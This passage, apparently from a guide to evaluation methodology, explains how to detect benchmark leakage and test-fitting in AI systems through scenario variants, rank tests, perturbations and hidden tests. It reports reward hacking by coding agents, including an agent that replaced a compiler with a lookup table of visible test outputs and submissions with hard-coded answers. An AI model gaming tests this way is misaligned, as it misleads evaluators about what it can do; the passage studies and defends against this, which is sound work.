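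|---|---|---|
| Names and roles | A sergeant and a villager | Any two names and roles |
| Order | Sergeant first | Either casualty first |
| Sergeant's breathing rate | 34 a minute | 31 to 38 a minute |
| Chances of survival | 30 and 85 per cent | 20 to 40 and 75 to 90 per cent |
| Wording | One description | Several paraphrases |

The limits on breathing rate keep the sergeant in the same clinical band. If the medics' guideline puts anyone above 30 breaths a minute in the most urgent group, a change from 34 to 37 makes no difference, but a change from 34 to 28 could give an expert a reason to decide differently.

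Whether a change preserves the answer also depends on which expert is the target. The evaluator can turn the sergeant into a shopkeeper if the expert wants to save the most lives, whoever they are, but that edit may change the credited choice if the expert favours members of the same unit.

Several medics then have to confirm the list by answering the altered versions as the target expert would, without knowing which version is the original. The evaluator discards any version on which they do not agree on the credited answer. The original has to pass the same review, because screening only the variants or only the original would make the screened side easier, just as screening only the reused set or only the fresh set would.

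### An exact rank test

Suppose the evaluator generates 20 versions of a scenario before the dry run, has medics review them all, and then picks one at random to show the teams. That version becomes the original, and the other 19 stay secret. In the final evaluation, the evaluator runs a team's system on all 20 and scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the team has not fitted its system to the original, the original is no more likely than any other version to score highest. Its chance of scoring strictly higher than all the others is therefore at most 1 in 20, and lower if versions can tie for first place.

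More generally, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of variants that score at least as high as the original) / (1 + number of variants).

If two of the 19 variants match or beat the original, p is 3/20, or 0.15. The smallest possible p with 19 variants is 0.05, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 variants. Ties raise p, so they can hide test-fitting but cannot cause a false alarm.

This test does not assume that scores follow any particular distribution. The intervals in the previous section rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many independent items roughly follow a bell curve. Most blind programmes have small benchmarks, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such intervals, though they work for benchmarks with thousands of questions, are usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones.

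The test requires the evaluator to treat every version alike, clearing the system's memory between versions and running each version the same number of times. The number of runs matters because agents can give very different results on repeated runs. In *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-5.2 carried out each of a set of biological data analyses four times. Its lists of results, such as genes, overlapped by only 0.43 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. If an evaluator ran the original once but averaged ten runs for each variant, the original's score would vary more than the others and rank first by chance too often.

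### Combining many scenarios

One scenario rarely provides much evidence, but the evaluator can combine the results of many. If it draws lots separately for 30 scenarios, an unfitted system should do strictly best on the original in at most 1.5 of them on average. The chance of this happening in five or more is at most 1.6 per cent. The calculation holds even if the scenarios resemble one another, because the lots are independent.

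Counting only first places can miss fitting in a system that often ranks the original third or fourth, so the evaluator can use the average rank instead. Without fitting or ties, the original's expected rank is 10.5 out of 20, and its average rank over 30 scenarios has a standard deviation of about 1.05. An average rank of 8 or better would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

Pass-fail scores produce many ties. On a single scenario, the original is strictly best only if it passes and all 19 variants fail. To pool the scenarios, let qᵢ be the share of the 20 versions of scenario i that the system passes. Without fitting, the original is a random pick from the 20 and passes with probability qᵢ. Over K scenarios, the expected number of originals that pass is therefore

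q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K.

Suppose a system faces 36 dry-run scenarios. It passes every version of 16 of them, no version of another four, and 12 of the 20 versions of each of the remaining 16. We would expect it to pass 16 + 16 × 0.6 = 25.6 of the originals. If it passes 31, it has passed 15 of the 16 originals in the mixed group. The chance of passing at least 15 of these, if it has a 60 per cent chance on each, is about 0.3 per cent, which is strong evidence of fitting. The other 20 scenarios provide no evidence because any version would have given the same result.

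When the shares differ between scenarios, a computer can do the calculation by simulation. It picks one version of each scenario at random, counts the passes, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how often the count is at least as high as the actual total.

### GSM-Symbolic and the objections to it

The best-known experiment with altered questions, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), did not choose its original questions at random. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They reviewed ten variants per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

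This gave them 50 sets of 100 questions to compare with the original set. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original set was above the centre of the scores on the variant sets. When they changed only the names, the original score was much closer to the centre. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had entered the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

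ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* pointed out a flaw in the comparison. The example template printed by Mirzadeh and colleagues could not generate the original question, because the original has 62 toys in total and the template draws totals from between 100 and 500. The original was therefore not a random sample from the template, and its smaller numbers were easier to add. From a separate test of addition, the article estimated that one model, Phi-3.5-mini, would get all the sums in this question right 82.1 per cent of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6 per cent with ranges that fit the original. The model's overall drop in the experiment was 5.9 points, so larger numbers could explain most of it if other templates had the same flaw.

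The article also tested whether chance could explain the differences. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. But Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published results by template, so the test used only total scores and could not account for some templates being harder than others.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and kept every answer. For each model, they used a mixed-effects regression like the one in the previous section to estimate the effect of changing a question, controlling for its template's difficulty. The effect was significant for eight models before correcting for multiple tests. They also confirmed that the variants contained larger numbers overall, and when they controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect remained significant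 for only four of the eight. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. The original finding therefore seems to hold for a few small models of that time, but not for language models in general.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a statement to each question that sounded relevant but should not have affected the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell sharply, from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent for GPT-4o. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with new statements because the original ones were never released. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable statements, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant to the answer. One that it rejected said that officials had later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which could change the number of points.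 Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024 when all the statements were included. When only the 117 were used, it fell by between 0 and 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Because a language model filtered the additions, it may have rejected those that confuse language models, including some that a person would ignore. A second AI auditor kept 36 per cent of the additions, compared with 12 per cent for the first, and accuracy still did not fall significantly. This result is a good reason for human experts to check every type of edit before an evaluator treats a wrong answer as the system's fault.

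### A test that needs no new scenarios

An evaluator that inherits an old test does not have the generator that produced the original scenarios. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) presents a test for this situation. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. For each photograph that a classifier labels correctly, the method looks for a shift of up to five pixels that makes the classifier mislabel it. It leaves photographs that the classifier already mislabels unchanged.

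This search naturally increases the number of errors, so the method counts each error at less than its full value, a correction called importance weighting. For m photographs, the corrected error rate is

(1/m) × Σ eᵢ / (1 + nᵢ),

where eᵢ is 1 if the classifier is wrong after the shift and 0 otherwise. The number nᵢ counts the neighbouring images that the method would shift onto the same final image.

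Suppose a classifier gets one image wrong but gets three slightly shifted versions of it right, and the method shifts each of those three to match the one it gets wrong. If the classifier has not been fitted to the test set, the test set is equally likely to contain any of the four images. In a large test set that contains one of each, the classifier makes one error on the four. After the shifts, it gets all four wrong, but each error counts as a quarter, so the total is still one. Now suppose the developers have tuned the classifier until it gets the exact test images right, so that the test set contains four images it gets right and none it gets wrong. The ordinary count is then zero, but the corrected count is still one. A large difference between the two error rates is therefore a sign of fitting.

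Werpachowski and colleagues first applied their method to the 1.27 million ImageNet images on which the classifier VGG16 had trained, where they expected to find fitting, and detected it with a confidence of 99.9994 per cent. On the ImageNet test set, they found no evidence of fitting. The p-value was 0.96 for VGG16 and 1 for a second classifier, ResNet-50, which they trained 120 times. These results agree with those of Recht and colleagues on rebuilt test sets, but they are weak support because, as Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge, the method could not detect fitting even to the training images when it had only about as many images as the test set contains.

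A triage evaluator can use a simple version of this idea by swapping the order of the two casualties. Suppose the original author chose the order at random, and a system changes its decision when the order is swapped on 20 scenarios, so it is right in only one order each time. Without test-fitting, it should be right in the original order about ten times, and the probability of it being right 16 or more times is about 0.6 per cent.

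### Telling fitting from brittleness

A brittle system's decisions change with details that should not matter, whether or not its developers have seen the scenario. If the original and the variants come from the same generator, brittleness does not invalidate the rank test. A brittle system may fail eight of the 20 versions, but the original is as likely as any other version to be among the eight.

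Many useful edits are not neutral in this way, because they add noise, clutter or awkward wording and so leave the original as the cleanest version. A brittle system will then do better on the original even if no one has fitted it. To allow for this, the evaluator can make the same kinds of edit to fresh scenarios and compare the two falls in score:

excess drop = (reused original − reused perturbed) − (fresh original − fresh perturbed).

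These invented scores, in per cent, show how different systems might behave. The fresh scenarios in this example come from new families.

| System | Reused, original | Reused, perturbed | Fresh, original | Fresh, perturbed | Excess drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 79 | 79 | 78 | 0 |
| Brittle | 80 | 65 | 79 | 64 | 0 |
| Fitted to exact scenarios | 90 | 72 | 72 | 71 | 17 |
| Fitted and brittle | 90 | 58 | 73 | 59 | 18 |
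| Fitted to the whole family | 90 | 89 | 70 | 69 | 0 |

Without the fresh columns, the brittle system and the system fitted to exact scenarios would be hard to distinguish, because their scores fall by similar amounts, 15 and 18 points. The system fitted to the whole family has no excess drop because its shortcut also works on the altered versions. The only sign of its fitting is the 20-point gap between reused and fresh originals, and the evaluator still has to check that the fresh families are not harder.

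The excess drop compares a system with itself, so a general difference in difficulty between the two sets largely cancels out. However, the edits must make both sets harder by the same amount. A paragraph of irrelevant text may barely affect performance on a long scenario but greatly reduce it on a short one.

### LIBERO-PRO and later robot tests

Some of the largest drops in score after small changes have been in robot control. In the LIBERO benchmark, a simulated robot arm carries out tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks, with the same instructions and with objects in almost the same places. Because of this design, a model can score well by replaying the movements it learned, without any leak of test data.

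Zhou and colleagues varied the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings and the task itself. They limited the size of each change and made sure the robot could still complete the task. Models that had scored above 90 per cent on the standard test often scored zero on the changed versions. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after the researchers moved the objects, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing usually stood.

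OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding when an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 when it was more than about 0.4 units away. An evaluator who tried only very small displacements might have missed these failures, so it is better to test several sizes of change.

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to separating fitting from brittleness. It compares π0.5, which learned LIBERO's tasks by imitating demonstrations, with the paper's own model, which learned them by trial and error and reasons in words before each movement. LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the benchmark, mostly changes the camera, lighting, background and image noise.

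| Model | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) | LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 20.8 |
| Tang and colleagues' model | 74.4 | 62.2 | 57.5 |

Both models lost about 12 points on LIBERO-Plus, so they seem about equally sensitive to changes in what the robot sees. When two objects swapped places, π0.5 lost 76 points and the other model lost 17. The figures for π0.5 come from earlier work by other groups, but a difference in set-up is unlikely to explain so large a gap. π0.5 depended more on the original layout, and it also scored higher on the standard test.

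*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity. Each model made 200 normal runs and 13,200 disturbed ones. The models' success rates ranged from 79 to 97 per cent in normal runs and from 40 to 63 per cent in disturbed ones. The disturbances included blurred images, delayed commands and misleading additions to the instruction, and the models had different weaknesses. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 per cent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur but only 2.2 per cent under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68 per cent at every level. These results measure brittleness well, but they cannot show how much of the fall came from test-fitting, because the study did not apply the same disturbances to tasks that were new to the models.

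Once a set of perturbations is public, developers can also train for it. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, trained a small model on LIBERO demonstrations that they had rearranged automatically, with objects in random places, new surroundings and reworded instructions. It scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, where the best earlier model of its type had scored 0.53. They took no layouts or instructions from LIBERO-PRO but varied several of the same things. In the group of longer tasks, the model did worst when the objects' appearance changed, which the training had not varied. The model does seem to act on where objects are, because its success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent when the researchers gave it shuffled object positions. An evaluator who wants to test robustness in general should still keep some types of edit secret.

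Singh and Kanjilal also noticed that LIBERO-PRO's average score can hide that a model is replaying movements. OpenVLA averages 0.52 although it solves none of the tests that change the objects' positions or the task. Its successes come from tests that change an object's appearance or the wording of the instruction, where the old movement still works. Edits to a triage question that keep the answer the same have the same weakness, because a system that has learned to always pick the villager can pass all 20 versions. The evaluator therefore also needs edits that change the answer.

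## Checking for hard-coded responses

A system that always picks the villager, whatever the survival figures, is giving a hard-coded response. A developer can write such a response into a program, but a language model can also learn one in training without anyone intending it.

The best-known case is Volkswagen, which sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during a test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software's clues included the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, according to the agency's list, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles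 in the United States*, had earlier measured three diesel cars on the road. One exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, yet both were under the limit on the standard laboratory cycle. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies these two as Volkswagens. The third car mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly rural route, so difficult driving may also produce a large gap.

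An evaluator who finds a similar gap has to work out what the system's answers depend on, and six checks can help. Like small edits to a scenario, most of these checks work best when the evaluator runs them on both fresh and reused scenarios.

### Removing the deciding facts

The evaluator deletes the facts that should decide a question and leaves the rest unchanged. In the question about the sergeant and the villager, those facts are the two survival figures. A system that answers from the facts then has to guess or say that it cannot decide, so over many two-option questions it should pick the answer marked correct no more than about half the time. On 40 such questions, a guessing system would get 27 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. A score that high suggests that the answers depend on something other than the deleted facts.

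A system may still answer correctly after facts are removed from a reused scenario, even if its responses aren't hard-coded. For example, a crushed leg is usually less deadly than a chest wound, so a system with some medical knowledge can still make a good guess about who will survive. The right baseline is therefore the system's score on fresh scenarios with the same kind of facts removed. That score may be well above chance.

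Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, applied this check to SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports described above. They gave ten models only the text of each report and the name of the project, and asked which file needed fixing. The projects have about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be right. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 per cent of the reports. The researchers then tried other bug reports for comparison, and repeated the analysis without reports that contained file paths or import statements, which can give the answer away. These are the results for o3:

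| Source of the bug reports | All reports (%) | Reports without paths or imports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Other reports from the full SWE-bench | 69 | 63 |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Reports from seven other popular projects | 55 | 47 |

These figures come from the paper's charts; the best score on other projects is slightly lower in the abstract, at 53 per cent. Either way, o3 could find the right file about half the time in projects outside the benchmark. Much of its 76 per cent score therefore does not require any memory of the test. A programmer who knows a project well could also find the right file.

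The fall from 63 to 50 per cent between the full SWE-bench and the newer reports is better evidence of memorisation, because knowing the projects should help with both. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 24 points, and newer bugs may be harder to locate. GPT-4.1 scored 16 points lower on other projects than on SWE-bench Verified, and Yang and colleagues found the same first-guess gap for that model with more closely matched pairs.

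Liang and colleagues also showed models only the lines of code that come just before each fix and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block word for word in 31.6 per cent of the tasks. This is suspicious, but they ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so they had no baseline for how many of these blocks were short or obvious enough to guess.

### Reversing the decision

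For the second check, the evaluator changes the deciding facts so that the other choice earns credit, for example by swapping the sergeant's and the villager's survival figures, and keeps the names, wording and order the same. An honest system should get both versions right, and the evaluator should give credit only if a system does so. A system that ignores the facts then scores zero, instead of the 50 per cent it would get if each version counted separately.

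Where no single answer is right, the evaluator can keep the scenario the same and change the target. *ALIGN* gives an example from the published triage dataset. A car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief is more seriously injured. With no target, a system based on the language model Mistral 7B treated the thief first because of those injuries. When instructed to give high weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's greater moral merit. Under the instructions for low moral desert, a system is supposed to decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct, so it should treat the thief first again.

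A system with a single stored answer cannot adjust to these changes. But a developer who has seen the credited answers for both targets could store one for each, and changing the target would not expose that system. The evaluator therefore also needs a version in which the two people exchange roles. In the table below, patient A is more seriously injured than patient B. A is the thief in the original, but in the exchanged version B is the thief and A tried to stop B, so A has both the greater merit and the greater need.

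| Version | Moral desert target | Credited choice | Responsive system | One stored answer | One stored answer per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High | B | B | B | B |
| Original | Low | A | A | B (wrong) | A |
| Roles exchanged | High | A | A | B (wrong) | B (wrong) |
| Roles exchanged | Low | A | A | B (wrong) | A |
| Correct answers | | | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The evaluator can measure responsiveness over a whole set of scenarios. If each has two options and the credited choice depends on the target, a system that makes the same choice under both targets is right exactly once. Its accuracy on high targets and its accuracy on low targets must then add up to 100 per cent. Let

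R = accuracy on high targets + accuracy on low targets − 100.

R is the percentage of scenarios on which the system switches in the right direction, minus the percentage on which it switches in the wrong direction. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, Falcon-7B was given no target and scored 60.6 per cent on high targets and 39.4 on low ones, so R was zero. An evaluator who tested only high targets would have thought it slightly aligned. Their best system, the aligned version of Llama 2 described earlier, had an R of 69.4.

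A low R may have causes other than stored answers. Falcon-7B had an R of about −3 even when its instructions included the target, and Hu and colleagues suspect that it handles such instructions differently from the other models. *ALIGN* reports that Llama-3.1-8B reached 75 per cent on continuing care, the tendency to stay with a current patient, but remained at 50 per cent on risk aversion even with a target. It may not have understood how to apply risk aversion. The evaluator can check whether a system can follow the target by changing it on fresh scenarios. A system that cannot follow the target will fail to switch on these as well, while a system with stored answers should have trouble only on the reused ones.

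Evaluator mistakes can also cause false alarms. After a swap, some other fact in the scenario may still favour the original choice, so medics need to review the swapped versions too.

### Changing names and order

A program can also look up its answer by a scenario's number or file name. To test for this, the evaluator changes only details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the file name, the labels of the options and the order of the scenarios. A system that doesn't rely on these details should make the same decisions as before, apart from its usual variation between runs. In SAIL-ON, the organisers trusted teams not to use syntactic cues, and relabelling the game's data would have helped to enforce that rule.

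An evaluator can learn more by swapping the identifying numbers of two scenarios than by giving them new ones. Suppose the first option earns credit in scenario 7 and the second option earns credit in scenario 12. If the evaluator swaps their numbers and the system now picks the second option in the original scenario 7 and the first in the original scenario 12, the numbers are almost certainly driving its answers. With new numbers, the system might only crash or guess, which could have other causes.

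In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this check on SWE-bench Verified. Their software translates between a project's real names and invented ones while an agent works on the code. In the web framework Django, for example, the QuerySet class might become LedgerSuite. The agent sees only the invented names, but its commands run on the original code, so the bug and the tests stay the same. The researchers also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code within files and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it does.

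Renaming alone lowered the success rates of three models by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate, for instance, fell from 44.6 to 37.2 per cent. Rewording the bug reports had almost no effect on any of the three. All the changes together lowered their rates by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks where they had found the strongest signs of leakage.

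These drops are hard to interpret because names in code carry meaning. A programmer can tell from "QuerySet" what the class is for, but "LedgerSuite" is misleading, so even an honest agent may do worse after the change. Chen and colleagues tested for this with 110 bug reports from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) both with and without the changes. This supports their view that the changes do not make bugs harder to fix, but the sample is small. The same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A similar loss here would be only about five reports, which chance could hide.

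Even if the whole drop comes from familiarity with the original names, the model may not have learned them from the test. Django is a popular framework, and a model that has learned its vocabulary from manuals and ordinary code will work faster in it. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the invented ones, and submitted the same fix both times. In a triage test, the evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by changing scenario numbers and file names, which contain no medical information.

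### Disturbing a memorised sequence of actions

In a game or simulation, a system can score well by replaying actions that worked before, as some of the robot models did. This is possible if the environment is deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same result. To detect it, the evaluator adds small delays or random disturbances. A system that responds to the current situation should adjust and score almost as well, while a memorised sequence soon stops working.

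The classic example comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games that researchers use to test learning programs. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes a program called the Brute, which records the action sequences it has tried and mostly repeats the best one so far. In an earlier study, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

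Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every step there is a 25 per cent chance that the game ignores the player's new action and repeats the previous one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from what is on the screen:

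| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96 per cent of its score in Asterix, while DQN lost 11 per cent. This drop was a much better sign of memorisation than a high normal score, which was unreliable because DQN beat the Brute in three of the five games even without sticky actions.

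The disturbance has to continue throughout the game. Starting each game from a random position isn't enough, because everything after the start remains predictable, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. An attentive player should also be able to correct the disturbance. In the game Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a player can cancel a move before reaching the edge, but a randomly substituted move may be fatal at once.

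Systems without hard-coded responses can lose points too. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents research software, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of ordinary learning programs, though the better of the two it compared stayed ahead. The agents in the table had also trained with sticky actions before researchers scored them that way. An evaluator who introduces a disturbance only in the final test should expect larger drops, even from systems without hard-coded responses, and should compare the drop with the one on fresh scenarios or the one for a reference system.

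In a simulated mass-casualty event, the evaluator could delay a pulse reading by a few seconds or change which casualty calls for help first. The delay must be too short to change whom an expert would treat. The check does not apply to a written question with a single decision, because it has no sequence of events to alter.

### Comparing visible and hidden tests

Coding agents usually revise a program until it passes a set of tests they can see. The evaluator can hold back other tests of the same requirements and run them at the end. A program written to meet the requirements should do about equally well on both sets if they are equally hard, but one with hard-coded answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones.

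*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks. One task was to write a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" only looked up each program in that table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected versions by their visible test scores, so it selected the table.

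Such cases were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test, each of which covered a single feature, but only 35 per cent of the hidden tests, which combined features. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden pass rates "reward hacking". That seems too broad, because the hidden tests were designed to be harder and a large gap may only mean that the program was incomplete. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to establish reward hacking.

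Hiding a random selection from one pool of tests makes the comparison fairer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this for 154 competition problems, hiding 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. Three coding agents attempted the problems, and 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found that seven were reward hacks such as hard-coded answers, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

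The check is less reliable than this half-and-half split suggests. Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems with faulty tests, some of which were nearly impossible to pass honestly. On the 145 sound problems, only two of the nine suspicious submissions were hacks.

The number of hidden failures can help separate the cases, since each of the four honest programs failed only one hidden test. Suppose the evaluator hides 10 of 30 tests at random and a program fails three of the 30. If the agent had written the program without seeing any tests, the chance that all three failures would be among the hidden ones is

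(10 × 9 × 8) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 3 per cent.

Real agents see the visible tests and fix the failures they find, so even a program without hard-coded responses will tend to fail more hidden tests than this calculation suggests. Someone still has to read the program to check whether its responses are hard-coded.

Hidden tests can also miss a shortcut. In three cases, Claude Code passed all the visible and hidden tests with a program that did not solve the general problem, because neither set contained enough difficult inputs. For a triage system, the evaluator might score the choice of patient openly and keep a second check secret, such as whether the medic has enough supplies for the recommended treatment. A system that has stored the correct choice of patient may still recommend a treatment the medic lacks the supplies to give.

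### Reading code, logs and reasoning

If the rules allow it, the evaluator can look for hard-coded responses directly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists warning signs in code, including branches that depend on sample inputs, expected text, local file paths or the names of test data. In a triage program, a line that checks whether the scenario number is 7 would be very suspicious, but one that checks whether a casualty is taking more than 30 breaths a minute probably just applies the medics' guideline. A legitimate program may contain many fixed numbers, but each should have a reason that also applies outside the test.

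Language models can do some of this reading. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues asked several models to judge whether submissions were legitimate. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which contained an adjustable number. But there were only 12 known cases across all the problems, and the researchers did not review every submission the judges passed, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. On the faulty problems, GPT-5 also flagged two programs that calculated the right answer and hard-coded only the number of decimal places the tests expected. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder for larger programs than for short competition answers.

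A system built on a language model may have little code to read, and its stored answers may be in the model's weights. The evaluator can still compare the system's instructions and worked examples with the text of the dry-run scenarios, and can check logs to see whether the system opened a file of old answers or searched for a scenario's exact wording. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, sometimes contain knowledge that was not in the prompt, such as the colour codes of ARC puzzles.

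However, traces are poor evidence that a response was not hard-coded, because a model can write a sensible justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Hu and colleagues' best system samples five answers under the high version of an attribute and five under the low version, then combines them in a weighted vote. It displays an explanation chosen at random from those that support the winning answer. An evaluator cannot tell from that explanation how the system reached its decision, because it omits the other samples and how close the vote was.

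The evaluator should confirm any finding from an inspection by experiment, because a suspicious branch may be left over from debugging and never run. If the code appears to depend on scenario number 7, the evaluator can give that number to a different scenario, run the system again and check whether it returns the stored answer.

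## Deciding whether leakage caused the gap

A team with a large gap may also have greatly improved its system over the past year. Before looking for a leak, the evaluator should work out how much of the team's rise in score can't be explained by such improvement.

### Splitting a rise into improvement and fitting

In the example with 60 scenarios per set, suppose the reused scenarios come from round 1, where the team passed 33 of them (55 per cent). In round 2 it passes 48 (80 per cent), a rise of 25 points. It also passes 39 of the 60 fresh scenarios (65 per cent), and the reference system indicates that the fresh set is 5 points harder. A system that scores 65 per cent on the fresh set should therefore score about 70 on the reused set without any fitting. The rise from 55 to 70 looks like improvement, and the last 10 points, from 70 to 80, look like fitting. If R₁ and R₂ are the team's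 scores on the reused set in the two rounds, F₂ is its fresh score and d is the difference in difficulty, then

R₂ − R₁ = (F₂ + d − R₁) + (R₂ − F₂ − d)

25 = 15 + 10.

The rise is clear. If the team passes 17 scenarios that it failed in round 1 and fails two that it passed, the 95 per cent interval for the rise is 12 to 38 points. The split between improvement and fitting is much less certain. The fitting part is the adjusted gap, which had an interval of −6 to 26 points when both systems ran on the same scenarios. If the reference system and the team's round 1 system disagreed on 15 of the reused scenarios, the interval for the improvement part is about −2 to 32 points. The results are consistent with 25 points of improvement and no fitting, or with 25 points of fitting and no improvement. Any error in d moves points from one part to the other. If the fresh set is really 10 points harder,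 improvement accounts for 20 points and fitting for 5.

An evaluator who kept a copy of the team's round 1 system can do better by running it on the fresh set. Suppose the copy passes 30 of the 60 fresh scenarios. The improvement is 65 − 50 = 15 points. This needs no correction for difficulty, because both versions ran on the same scenarios and the scenarios were new to both. If the two versions get different results on 15 scenarios, the interval is about 3 to 27 points, so the evaluator can at least say the system has improved.

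The split in the formula also assumes that leakage did not affect the round 1 score. Suppose an earlier leak had already added 5 of the 55 points. The team's real improvement is then 20 points, and only 5 of the 10 points of fitting are new. Running the stored copy on the fresh set would also show this, because it would score about 45 per cent instead of 50. The formula also requires the same scoring and settings in both rounds. If the fresh scenarios come from the old template, the formula will count any shortcut that works across that template's scenarios as improvement.

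The hardest assumption to defend is that real improvement helps equally on reused and fresh scenarios. A team may have learned something real that helps mainly on the reused ones.

### Narrow learning and coaching

A distinction from school testing is useful here. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposed classifying the ways teachers prepare pupils by their likely effect on what a score means. Koretz and Béguin describe two ways, short of cheating, that preparation can inflate scores. Reallocation shifts teaching time towards tested topics and away from others. Coaching teaches details of the test that do not matter to the skill it is supposed to measure.

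After reallocation, pupils do know more about the tested topics. The inflation arises when someone treats the total score as a measure of the whole subject. Suppose triage is half wounds and half burns, but the test covers only wounds. A team works on wounds and raises its system's score on them from 55 to 80 per cent, while the system's performance on burns stays at 55. The 25-point rise is accurate for wounds, but the system's ability at triage as a whole has risen by only 12.5 points.

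Coaching distorts the results on individual topics as well. Koretz and Béguin give the example of advising pupils to answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating options. Coaching can also use real content. A preparation book for the Massachusetts test singled out the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because the test often included it. The rule is worth knowing, but a pupil who learns it to pass may know little else about triangles. A triage team might similarly notice that every dry-run question on bleeding depended on whether the medic had a tourniquet, and teach its system that one rule.

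To tell the two apart, the evaluator can vary topic and presentation separately in the fresh scenarios. These invented scores, in per cent, assume that the sets are equally hard:

| Team | Reused scenarios | Old topics, new presentation | New topics, old presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
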